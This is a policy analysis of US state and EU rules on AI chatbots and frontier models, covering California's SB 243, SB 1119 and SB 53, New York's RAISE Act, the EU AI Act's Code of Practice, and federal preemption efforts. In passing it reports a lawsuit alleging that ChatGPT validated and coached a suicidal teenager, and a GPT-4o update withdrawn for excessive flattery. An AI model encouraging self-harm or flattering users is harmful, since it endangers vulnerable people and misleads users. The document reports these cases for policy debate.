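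Nobody appears to have sued to block a chatbot safety law by early December 2026. The closest cases concern warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade association, sued the state on November 13 over a law that makes websites display state-written warnings. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reports a similar suit against California's social media warning law. SB 243's warning about suitability for minors could face the same kind of objection because it expresses a judgement about the product.

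Companies have good reasons not to sue over SB 243. Its duties are fairly light, and challenging a law about teenage suicide would bring terrible publicity. The lawyer Kandi Parsons, quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Parsons, 2026), says companies generally prefer their competitors to operate under the same requirements. But she expects First Amendment challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws.

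### The ballot proposal and Adam's Law

After the veto, the dispute moved to the ballot. OpenAI and Common Sense Media each proposed a measure on children and AI, then merged them in January 2026. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* calls the partnership surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill from Common Sense Media. The joint measure would have required age checks, banned advertising aimed at children and restricted simulated romance, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Child-safety and civil-society groups objected to its terms and to a company helping to write its own rules, and the backers put it on hold.

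The legislature took over with SB 1119. Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and coached him. CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), from the bill's industry opponents, asks for amendments but praises the bill for keeping the subject in the legislature instead of on the ballot.

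The Senate passed its version of SB 1119 39–0 in May, and the Assembly passed the final version 64–4 on August 31. Newsom signed it on September 10. Kate Sanchez, a Republican coauthor, had voted against AB 1064 in committee but later voted for its final version, as the roll calls and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* show.

*A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the legislators who wrote the act, says the act builds on AB 1064's list of harmful outputs. It covers self-harm, sexually explicit material, romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. AB 1064 would have banned any chatbot foreseeably capable of such outputs, but the act instead makes operators liable for failing to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. This answers Newsom's objection, since a company can take reasonable measures without excluding every minor.

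The act also requires risk assessments before release, independent audits, notice to parents about self-harm, and default limits on usage time, notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. A time limit applies whatever the child is discussing, so it is easier to defend as content-neutral than a ban on flattery. The act checks age using an age bracket that parents set on a device, which identifies nobody and burdens adults less than showing identification would.

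Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the final bill. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that late amendments let families sue in fewer situations, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive influenced them. Padilla's other follow-up bill, SB 300, passed the Senate 38–0 in January and was before an Assembly committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

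The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), applied the commercial-speech tests to the bill's notices and advertising limits and found both acceptable. It contrasted the advertising rules with the vague duties in the children's design law at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. But its First Amendment discussion did not cover the list of forbidden answers, the part of the bill a court would examine most closely.

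The Assembly committee's staff discussed the list. Quoting the law professor Cass Sunstein, they took the position that the government can stop AI that is "operating on its own". This position leaves out listeners' rights, although the staff also reprint Sunstein's warning that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. The staff added that the bill mostly covers statements that an adult would probably be liable for making to a child. That is plausible for sexual solicitation, but no adult is liable for flattering a child or discouraging her from taking a break.

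### What separate bills gained and cost

The veto of AB 1064 shows the main advantage of separate bills. A California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must accept or reject its policy provisions as a whole. If Wiener had put AB 1064's rules in SB 53, Newsom would have had to accept them or veto the state's first frontier AI law. Because the bills were separate, he could veto AB 1064 without affecting the other two.

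Separation matters less in court, because a combined act could have included a severability clause like SB 243's, under which the rest of the law stays in force if a court strikes down one provision. But separate bills also have separate legislative records. The committee reports on SB 1119 quote disturbing conversations at length and explain why chatbots should not say such things. If SB 53 had been part of the same bill, a company challenging it could have cited those reports as evidence of a purpose to control speech.

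Chatbot child-safety bills and frontier AI safety bills also draw different coalitions, though these overlap somewhat. SB 1119's supporters include the Los Angeles school district, the California Catholic Conference and Mothers Against Media Addiction, groups with no obvious interest in model weights. The advocacy group Encode supported SB 1119 and had also co-sponsored SB 53. Parents could still support chatbot rules without taking a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

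The two kinds of bill also suit different enforcers. A family can identify the injury a chatbot caused and has a strong reason to sue. Nobody in particular is injured when a developer publishes a vague safety framework, so the Attorney General is the natural plaintiff under SB 53. But private suits increase the pressure on companies to overblock. A company that could face claims from thousands of families may decide to end every conversation about suicide, including one with a teenager looking for help.

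One drawback of separate bills is duplication. A company such as OpenAI now reports critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, will report crisis referrals to the Office of Suicide Prevention, and must send child-safety audits to the Attorney General. Each law has its own definitions. TechNet, a trade group, complained about overlap even between SB 1119 and SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would cost startups disproportionately.

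A more serious objection is that separate bills leave harms to individuals outside the frontier safety system. SB 53 does not require a developer to test whether a new model encourages self-harm. Yet some of these problems begin in the model rather than the app. Sycophancy, for example, arises when developers train a model on human ratings that reward agreeable answers. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because the model had become too flattering.

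SB 1119 meets much of this objection by requiring pre-release assessments and independent audits. California therefore requires such audits for companion chatbots but not for frontier developers' work on catastrophic risk, an odd result that a single bill might have avoided. A gap remains because SB 1119 regulates operators. A startup that builds a companion app on another company's model can filter the model's answers, but it may not be able to correct the training that produced them.

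### Whether anyone planned the separation

The available evidence suggests that chatbot child-safety rules ended up in separate bills because the bills had different authors and backers. The California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) calls the bill "author-sponsored", while Common Sense Media promoted AB 1064. Tech Policy Press describes the two as "dueling proposals". Legislators probably would not have needed two competing child-safety bills if they had planned to divide AI legislation into catastrophic risk and child safety.

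Legislators also normally addressed different AI subjects in separate bills that session. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes bills on pricing algorithms, deepfakes, police reports and altered photographs in property advertisements. Wiener voted for AB 1064, so opposition to regulating chatbots for child safety does not explain why he left the subject out of SB 53. The committee analyses and veto message do not mention an agreement to keep the subjects apart.

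Wiener had an obvious reason to keep a second controversy out of his bill, but the only coordination these documents show is between the legislators behind the rival chatbot bills, who came together on a single bill, SB 1119.

### Chatbot laws in other states and the federal exception

Chatbot rules have spread much faster than frontier laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts more than 100 companion-chatbot bills and 14 enacted laws by July 1. Republicans controlled the legislature and governorship in eight of the enacting states, and Democrats in six. Most of the laws build on the 2025 California and New York statutes. They require notices that the chatbot is not human and set rules on self-harm and sexual content for minors. The parties disagree more about age verification and parental oversight, where Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter.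 Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, suggests that lawmakers could use Florida's case against OpenAI to identify alleged problems to prohibit.

The Trump administration's December 2025 executive order, which criticized Colorado for altering "truthful outputs," also directed officials to draft a federal law that would displace state AI rules, except those on child safety. Brennen thinks this exception may have encouraged states to legislate on the subject. However, the exception only limits what the administration may propose to Congress, and it covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so a chatbot rule that violates the First Amendment gets no protection from it.

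The exception also shows that politicians in both parties will accept some rules about what AI says. Hardly anyone in either party defends a chatbot that gives a suicidal child information about methods, even if the information is accurate. Colorado's law met resistance because people disagreed about what counted as discrimination, but they largely agree that a machine should not encourage a child to die. That agreement makes a chatbot bill easier to pass, but it would not protect the bill in court. The video-game law in *Brown* also had support from both parties and was struck down.

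## Comparing the European definition, which includes manipulation

No US frontier law covers a model that manipulates millions of voters, but the European Union's rules do. They cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as SB 53 does, as well as mass manipulation. They can also extend to discrimination and false content in some cases. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

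### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The rules are part of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and calls the dangers of advanced models "systemic risks". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

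The AI Act's definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and "society as a whole" could cover almost any political complaint. SB 53 keeps such complaints out with a closed list, while the AI Act relies mainly on the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. For example, a flood of insults is probably not a systemic risk, because a cheap program can already post thousands of them.

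The European Commission's *Recital 110* is more explicit about speech. It lists effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as possible systemic risks. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but imposes no duties itself. An American drafter would avoid the word "false", because a company could quote it in court as evidence that the state wanted to decide what was true.

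A model comes under the rules in two main ways. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The rules have no revenue test, so a startup can have the same basic duties as Google.

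According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a company whose model qualifies must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The duty to mitigate goes further than SB 53, which does not require a developer to reduce any risk to a particular level.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code gets more legal certainty than one that proves compliance in its own way. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk.

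The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, names four risks that every signatory must assess for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The experts defined harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at either large numbers of people or those who make high-stakes decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The experts emphasized long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and warned of damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

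Some of this wording is narrow. A chatbot that gives one user a bad argument about immigration is not targeting a large population. But identifying "distortion" requires knowing what people would have believed without the influence. The definition also doesn't require the influence to be hidden or the arguments to be false, so read literally, it could cover an open and accurate campaign that persuaded millions of people to stop smoking. The word "harmful" presumably excludes that campaign, but then someone has to decide which changes of opinion are harmful.

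### What a signatory must do about manipulation

A signatory first writes scenarios for how the risk might arise, such as a foreign government using the model to impersonate voters. It then gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

Before release, the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable. To do this, it needs measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The experts did not set the tiers, so a company might, for example, set its lowest tier at a model that persuades as well as a campaign leaflet, and a higher one at a model that changes more minds in ten minutes than a trained canvasser. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

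If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It could filter the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, or give full access only to customers it has checked. These methods affect speech very differently. A model that refuses all requests for political arguments can't help an honest candidate write them, whereas a limit on how many accounts one customer can run mostly affects people operating fake ones.

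Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model. The report must list the topics on which the company wants the model to refuse instructions. This requirement resembles the one for reports on content rules that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, although the AI Office does not choose the topics and the report is confidential. The company must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so Europeans may learn less than Californians about how a company manages a risk that both systems cover.

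The AI Office can ask for documents, run its own tests and request corrections. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without dictating them.

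Her criticism applies especially to manipulation. Experts can agree that a working nerve agent is dangerous, but they have no agreed threshold for when a model is too persuasive. Letting companies set that threshold keeps officials from setting a limit on political argument, but it also lets a company set the threshold too high for its models ever to reach.

### How discrimination and disinformation left the mandatory list

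The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks, according to Latham & Watkins: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the draft linked manipulation to disinformation, misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". This description might have covered accurate speech too, since a model that correctly lists a newspaper's mistakes could reduce trust in the media.

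The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) separated "selected" risks from "additional risks for consideration". The third draft (March 2025) called the additional risks optional and moved discrimination into that category. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) lists the other optional risks, including threats to privacy, free expression and democratic processes, as well as "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". Two of these writers belonged to the large working group that commented on the drafts, and the third had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament.

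The experts gave two reasons. They read the Act as covering only risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities, and they thought the rest were better handled by other laws, including the EU's data-protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. American sponsors may have thought the same about bias and misinformation, but the record of SB 53 contains no such explanation.

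*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, disputes both reasons. The DSA's risk-assessment duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many AI developers run neither. The AI Act's own rules on discrimination mostly bind companies that build finished systems, which may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability and therefore meets the experts' test.

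CDT's case is stronger on discrimination than on false content. Evaluators can measure how a model treats dialect speakers without settling any political question, but to assess "false content" they must first decide what is false.

The final Code is a compromise. Only the four risks listed above are always mandatory, and the definition of manipulation no longer mentions misinformation or trust in the media. But when a signatory looks for further systemic risks, it must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, democratic processes and false content. The signatory may conclude that none of them is a systemic risk from its model. If it does identify one, it must assess that risk too, though it may use criteria other than capability tiers where tiers are unsuitable.

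Freedom of expression is on the same list, so a signatory that makes its model refuse every political question might have to consider whether that safeguard harms free speech. No American frontier law requires developers to consider this.

### One election campaign under both systems

Suppose a political consultancy uses a frontier model to hold private conversations with 3 million voters in the six weeks before an election. The model poses as a neighbor or fellow parent, remembers what each voter has said, and adapts its arguments. One voter in 100 switches candidates. Those 30,000 switches change the margin by 60,000 votes, enough to overturn a 50,000-vote lead, without causing any deaths or property damage.

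SB 53 does not apply, because the campaign causes no casualties or property damage and the law does not list persuasion as a route to catastrophe. The developer did not have to test for such a use before release and does not have to report it afterward. A 2018 California law forbids people to hide that an account is a bot in order to deceive voters, but it applies to the consultancy, not the developer.

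In an EU country, a developer that had signed the Code would have had to assess the risk of this kind of campaign before releasing the model. If the model had reached a risk tier that the developer itself considered unacceptable, the developer should have held it back or added safeguards. A developer that had not signed would still have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Act. The campaign would not prove that either developer broke the law, since a careful assessment can turn out to be wrong.

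Whether the developer must report the campaign is less clear. CDT notes that serious incidents under the Act include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The consultancy recorded people's political opinions while hiding who was collecting them, which probably breaks data-protection law, so the developer may have to file a report once it finds out. That duty would arise from the misuse of data, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention distorted elections.

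Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act prohibits some AI systems that manipulate people. But the ban requires significant harm, and a court would have to decide whether being talked into voting for someone is a harm. The Act separately treats systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but legislators have postponed the rules for that category until December 2027.

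| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25, or a Commission decision |
| Revenue test | $500 million for the heavier duties | None |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No number |
| Mass persuasion | Outside the definition | Signatories always assess it |
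| Discrimination | Outside the definition | Signatories consider it, and assess it if they find a systemic risk |
| Releasing a model whose risk the developer finds unacceptable | Allowed unless the developer's framework rules it out | Signatories may not proceed |
| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions | A summary, where needed to address the risk |

### Why European courts are likely to accept the category

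European courts protect free expression, including speech that shocks or offends, but they weigh it against other rights. The European Convention on Human Rights attaches "duties and responsibilities" to this freedom and allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly permits proportionate limits to protect the rights of others. A European judge therefore asks whether a rule's harm to speech is disproportionate to its benefits, rather than presuming that a rule about content is invalid.

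In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on political advertising on television and radio. The ban had stopped an animal-rights group from broadcasting a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted that wealthy groups might otherwise distort public debate through a powerful medium. Three years earlier, in *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court had ruled that preventing such distortion did not justify limiting political spending. The Code's definition of manipulation also centers on "distortion," so an American court would already be suspicious of the idea behind it.

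The EU and the US also treat foreign propaganda differently. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU temporarily banned broadcasts by RT France, a channel funded by the Russian state, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that year. In the 1965 case about communist mail, the US Supreme Court did not even let the post office require readers to request foreign propaganda in writing before delivering it.

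American law also protects much of what makes the imagined campaign seem sinister. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. Under *Alvarez*, a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. A state could still argue that a machine posing as a neighbor to 3 million people is closer to fraud than to an unsigned leaflet, and a narrow rule against such impersonation might survive. A duty to limit how persuasive a model is on political subjects would almost certainly face strict scrutiny and would probably fail.

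A test of persuasiveness does not have to favor one opinion, however. Researchers can ask people for their views on a tax, let them talk to a model and ask again. A model that argues for the tax and one that argues against it get the same score if they change the same number of minds. An American legislature that wanted some of the European protection could require developers to publish the methods and results of any such tests they run, without setting a maximum score or requiring a judgment about harm. A court could still strike down this requirement as compelled speech if it found the disclosures too weakly related to what customers buy, so a drafter who wanted the requirement would be wise to put it in a separate bill.

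The European balancing test gives a company less certainty than a strong presumption, because a judge may weigh the same interests differently in the next case. It also relies on officials to be honest about the harms they say they are preventing. But a European developer could challenge an order to make its model refuse lawful political arguments, and the Commission would have to justify the order as proportionate.

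### The charge that Europe exports censorship

Vice President JD Vance put the American objection to European leaders at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but objected to stopping adults from accessing opinions that a government considers misinformation. In Munich three days later, he criticized Romania, whose Constitutional Court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of covert promotion on social media. Vance argued that a democracy was not very strong to begin with if a foreign country's online advertising could destroy it.

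The dispute grew in July 2025, when Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the EU of using the DSA to censor speech worldwide. That December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called efforts to censor Americans. One of them was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped bring in the DSA.

Most of these complaints concern social media platforms, not the Code, although the administration did criticize the EU's confirmation of the Code in August 2025, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The argument about platforms also extends easily to AI. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it makes the model less persuasive to satisfy the AI Office, a user in Ohio gets the less persuasive model too. That user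 has no First Amendment claim, because the amendment does not bind the EU or a private company.

European officials deny that their digital rules amount to censorship, and the Commission responded to the visa bans by calling free expression a fundamental right in Europe. The best defense of the Code is that it concerns what models can do and how companies deploy them, not which lawful opinions people may hold. A signatory has to consider whether its model could manipulate a large population. The definition does not distinguish a campaign for a nationalist party from one for a green party, and the company sets its own risk tiers.

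This reply works well for the definition of manipulation but less well for the examples elsewhere in the Code, because hateful or false content is often lawful in Europe, and a company that treats it as a possible systemic risk has to consider messages as well as capabilities. The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced models removes much of this problem, since people spread false stories long before such models existed. CDT opposed this same narrow reading. If the rights groups had persuaded the experts to make every item on the list mandatory, they would also have strengthened the American critics' case.

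The critics are also right that vague duties can affect speech without any order from an official. A company that isn't sure what the AI Office will accept may decide that refusing political requests is the easiest safeguard. The Code gives it some reason not to, because it lists harm to free expression as an example of a possible risk, but companies must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

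### Who signed, and what companies promise

Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories of the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Meta must still obey the Act, but it refused to sign the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI".

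xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. This is a surprising choice for a company that has sued California and Colorado over compelled speech, because the chapter it accepted is the one that covers manipulation. It does not follow that xAI approves of the category. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with systemic risks anyway, and signing may have been the easiest way to comply. But xAI evidently did not find the chapter so close to censorship that it had to stay out.

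The companies' frameworks differ on manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its main safety framework tracks. It said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework that September, with a warning level for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

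Both companies signed the Code, so in Europe both must assess manipulation whatever their own categories are. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work fits the Code. A company can comply with the Code without restoring persuasion to its main public framework, because the AI Office receives the complete version and the public may get only a summary. A public framework that omits manipulation therefore doesn't show that the company has failed to assess it.

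### Whether manipulation reaches California through international standards

SB 53 could be read as bringing the European category into American law indirectly. A large developer's framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Code comes from a regional regulator, so it is probably not an international standard in the usual sense. But most leading Western developers have signed it, so California could plausibly call it an industry-consensus best practice.

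Even then, the duty would not require anyone in California to assess manipulation. A developer has to describe its approach to such standards, which may be to use only the parts on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The act also defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a standard on political persuasion falls outside it. New York's stricter wording would make developers explain their approach at greater length, but it would not add to the harms covered.

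A more realistic problem arises if a company publishes one framework for both Europe and California. If the framework includes a promise to restrict customers who use the company's model for mass persuasion, and the company breaks it, California's Attorney General might seek a penalty. The company would reply that its commitments on manipulation are not part of the framework as the California act defines it. That seems the better reading, but a cautious company would still put its European promises in a separate document, which would be harder for Californians to find.

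To settle both questions, the act could refer to "standards for managing catastrophic risk" instead of standards in general, and state that a developer's commitments about other risks are not enforceable under it. Companies could then publish a single framework without their European commitments about persuasion becoming enforceable speech rules in California.

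## Defending the limits after the law passes

A frontier act that leaves out bias and misinformation can still come to cover them, because other people will write rules under the act, interpret it and amend it. No statute can stop a later legislature from amending it, but the text can make it hard for an agency, a purchasing office or a court to widen the act without an amendment.

### Rulemaking in New York

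The RAISE Act's oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. The office may write rules to implement the act, but state courts limit how far such rules can go. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down a ban on smoking in many public places because a health council had adopted it by regulation after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on one. In 2014 the same court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons.

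Under these decisions, a rule that added "large-scale disinformation" to the definition of catastrophic risk would almost certainly fail, since the legislature wrote a closed list. A rule that interprets words already in the act has a better chance of surviving. Unless the act defines "serious injury" and "cyberattack", the office could stretch either term to cover the effects of speech without adding an entry to the list.

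The office can also pressure companies without writing a rule. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, who then ran the same department, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to gun-rights groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had privately offered an insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with such groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official who calls a developer and suggests reconsidering its chatbot's answers on abortion would raise the same problem, and a clause that restricts only formal rules would not cover the call.

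### California's yearly review and state purchasing

California gives its agencies less discretion. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations in its yearly review, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This is slower than rulemaking, so if a small model turned out to be dangerous in October, the state might need most of a year to cover it.

A bill that updates the computing threshold also gives legislators a chance to add other provisions. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, reports that other states are pairing child-safety policies with frontier-model mandates, partly to get around the president's executive order, which exempts child-safety laws. California's constitution limits each bill to one subject, but courts apply that rule loosely, and a judge might well accept "AI safety" as a single subject.

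State purchasing is another way content rules could enter the law. Governor Newsom's purchasing order of March 2026 deals with bias and free speech, two subjects missing from SB 53, which he had signed six months earlier. A state has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, so the order does not by itself widen the act. But if a vendor answered a purchasing officer's questions about bias by adding a section to its published safety framework, the Attorney General might try to enforce that section under SB 53. To prevent this, the act could state that promises made to a state buyer are enforceable only under the contract.

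### Text that limits later readings

The closed list is the best protection because a judge can enforce it without deciding a constitutional question, but other clauses can weaken it. Many California statutes require courts to construe them liberally, and a lawyer could cite such a clause to support a broad reading of "evading control". In a frontier act, limiting that clause to the whistleblower sections would be safer.

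A construction clause tells officials and courts how to read everything else. To be more useful than Colorado's vague promise not to burden free speech, it should name the decisions it restricts:

> No rule, guidance, request or enforcement decision under this act may add harms to the definition of catastrophic risk, or depend on the viewpoint, truth or offensiveness of a model's output. An official may still consider whether instructions for a listed weapon would work.

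A weapons protocol is dangerous only if it is accurate, so without the second sentence, the ban on considering truth would make the weapons entry unworkable. The words "guidance" and "request" cover the kind of pressure alleged in the Vullo case. Developers might cite the clause to resist reasonable demands, such as one for a suspected attacker's conversations, but the clause restricts officials' reasons for acting and does not forbid anyone to read the output.

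Legislators include a severability clause so that if a court strikes down one provision, it will keep the rest. Courts consider the clause but don't treat it as decisive. California judges ask whether they can remove the invalid words cleanly, whether the remaining text works without them, and whether the legislature would have wanted what is left. New York judges mostly ask the last question.

If a court struck down the duty to publish summaries of risk assessments, probably SB 53's weakest provision, incident reports and whistleblower protections would work as before. If the court instead removed weapons assistance from the definition of catastrophic risk, the act would still cover cyberattacks and loss of control, but a judge might doubt that legislators wanted a catastrophe law that ignored biological weapons. The legislature could remove that doubt with one sentence declaring that it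 would have enacted each entry in the definition without the others.

Private lawsuits could also extend the act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the catastrophic-risk standard as creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". That goes further than the text, which penalizes failures to publish, report and follow a framework. But California law can presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Victims of a biological attack might therefore use a breach of SB 53 in a lawsuit. The family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm could not easily do so, because the legislature did not design SB 53 to prevent that injury.

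### How federal officials treated the two laws

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), the December order that criticized Colorado, gave federal agencies several ways to challenge state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) lists the order's grounds for lawsuits by the Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force: interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal law, and anything "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". LawAI, a legal research institute, reads the last phrase as allowing any legal basis the department can find. A First Amendment claim would have to rely on that phrase. Federal lawyers were therefore likely to start with commerce and preemption, however carefully California and New York had drafted their laws.

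The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, 2026. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* reported no lawsuits at first and explained that, under the order, the Commerce Department was expected to identify suitable targets. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Andy Jung, in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, calls the outcome the task force's first victory, although Colorado had agreed to pause enforcement. The Justice Department has since created a second AI task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement.

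Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy (2026), Republicans from Colorado and New York, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on February 19 to suggest laws for his department to review. They objected that the RAISE Act imposed annual audits and broad liability, and that it made New York a de facto national regulator, which raised "serious concerns under the Commerce Clause". Their research was poor. The final act requires no outside audit, and their footnote for the audit claim cites a press release from May 2025, a month before the legislature passed the bill. The amendment that replaced much of the original text was already pending when they wrote.

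The representatives mentioned that Trump wanted state laws checked against the First Amendment, yet they made no free-speech objection to the RAISE Act. This may reflect its drafters' success, but the representatives also attacked Colorado's law mainly on economic grounds, citing an estimate of 40,000 lost jobs by 2030, so they may just have preferred economic arguments. They did not name SB 53, but they were writing about their home states and had no particular reason to discuss California.

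A policy on AI accuracy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in mid-2026 provides better evidence. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the commission would use its power over deceptive practices against companies that steer a model's answers toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. The FTC cited Colorado's law as its example of a state law that seemed to coerce companies into altering outputs, and argued that federal law displaces such a law where the two conflict.

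Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the commission does not object to preventing cyberattacks or blocking illegal content. Many of the safeguards in a frontier developer's framework would fall into these categories. Refusing to give information about a weapon is less certain, since publishing it is not always illegal. But SB 53 requires developers to describe their safeguards publicly, while the commission objects to steering that companies hide.

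| Federal action | Colorado SB 24-205 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Evans and Langworthy letter, February 2026 | Criticized for vagueness and cost | Criticized for audits, liability and national reach | Not named |
| Justice Department litigation, April 2026 | Joined xAI's suit | No known case | No known case |
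| FTC proposal, mid-2026 | Used as the example | No known mention | No known mention |

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as "immediately becoming a top target in Washington". Federal officials opposed state frontier laws in general, as CSIS observes, but in these formal actions they singled out Colorado far more often.

### Whether Commerce published its list

The December order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* states that the department published the evaluation that day and listed SB 53 in it. Jung wrote on June 22 that the department had yet to publish anything.

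Jung is the more reliable source. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* also reports that the FTC issued its AI policy statement on March 11, but the commission's own announcement describes a proposal open for comment until July 31. Both wiki dates match deadlines in the executive order, so its editors may have recorded planned events as completed. Before the deadline, S&P Global Market Intelligence had reported that the department was expected to publish by March 11.

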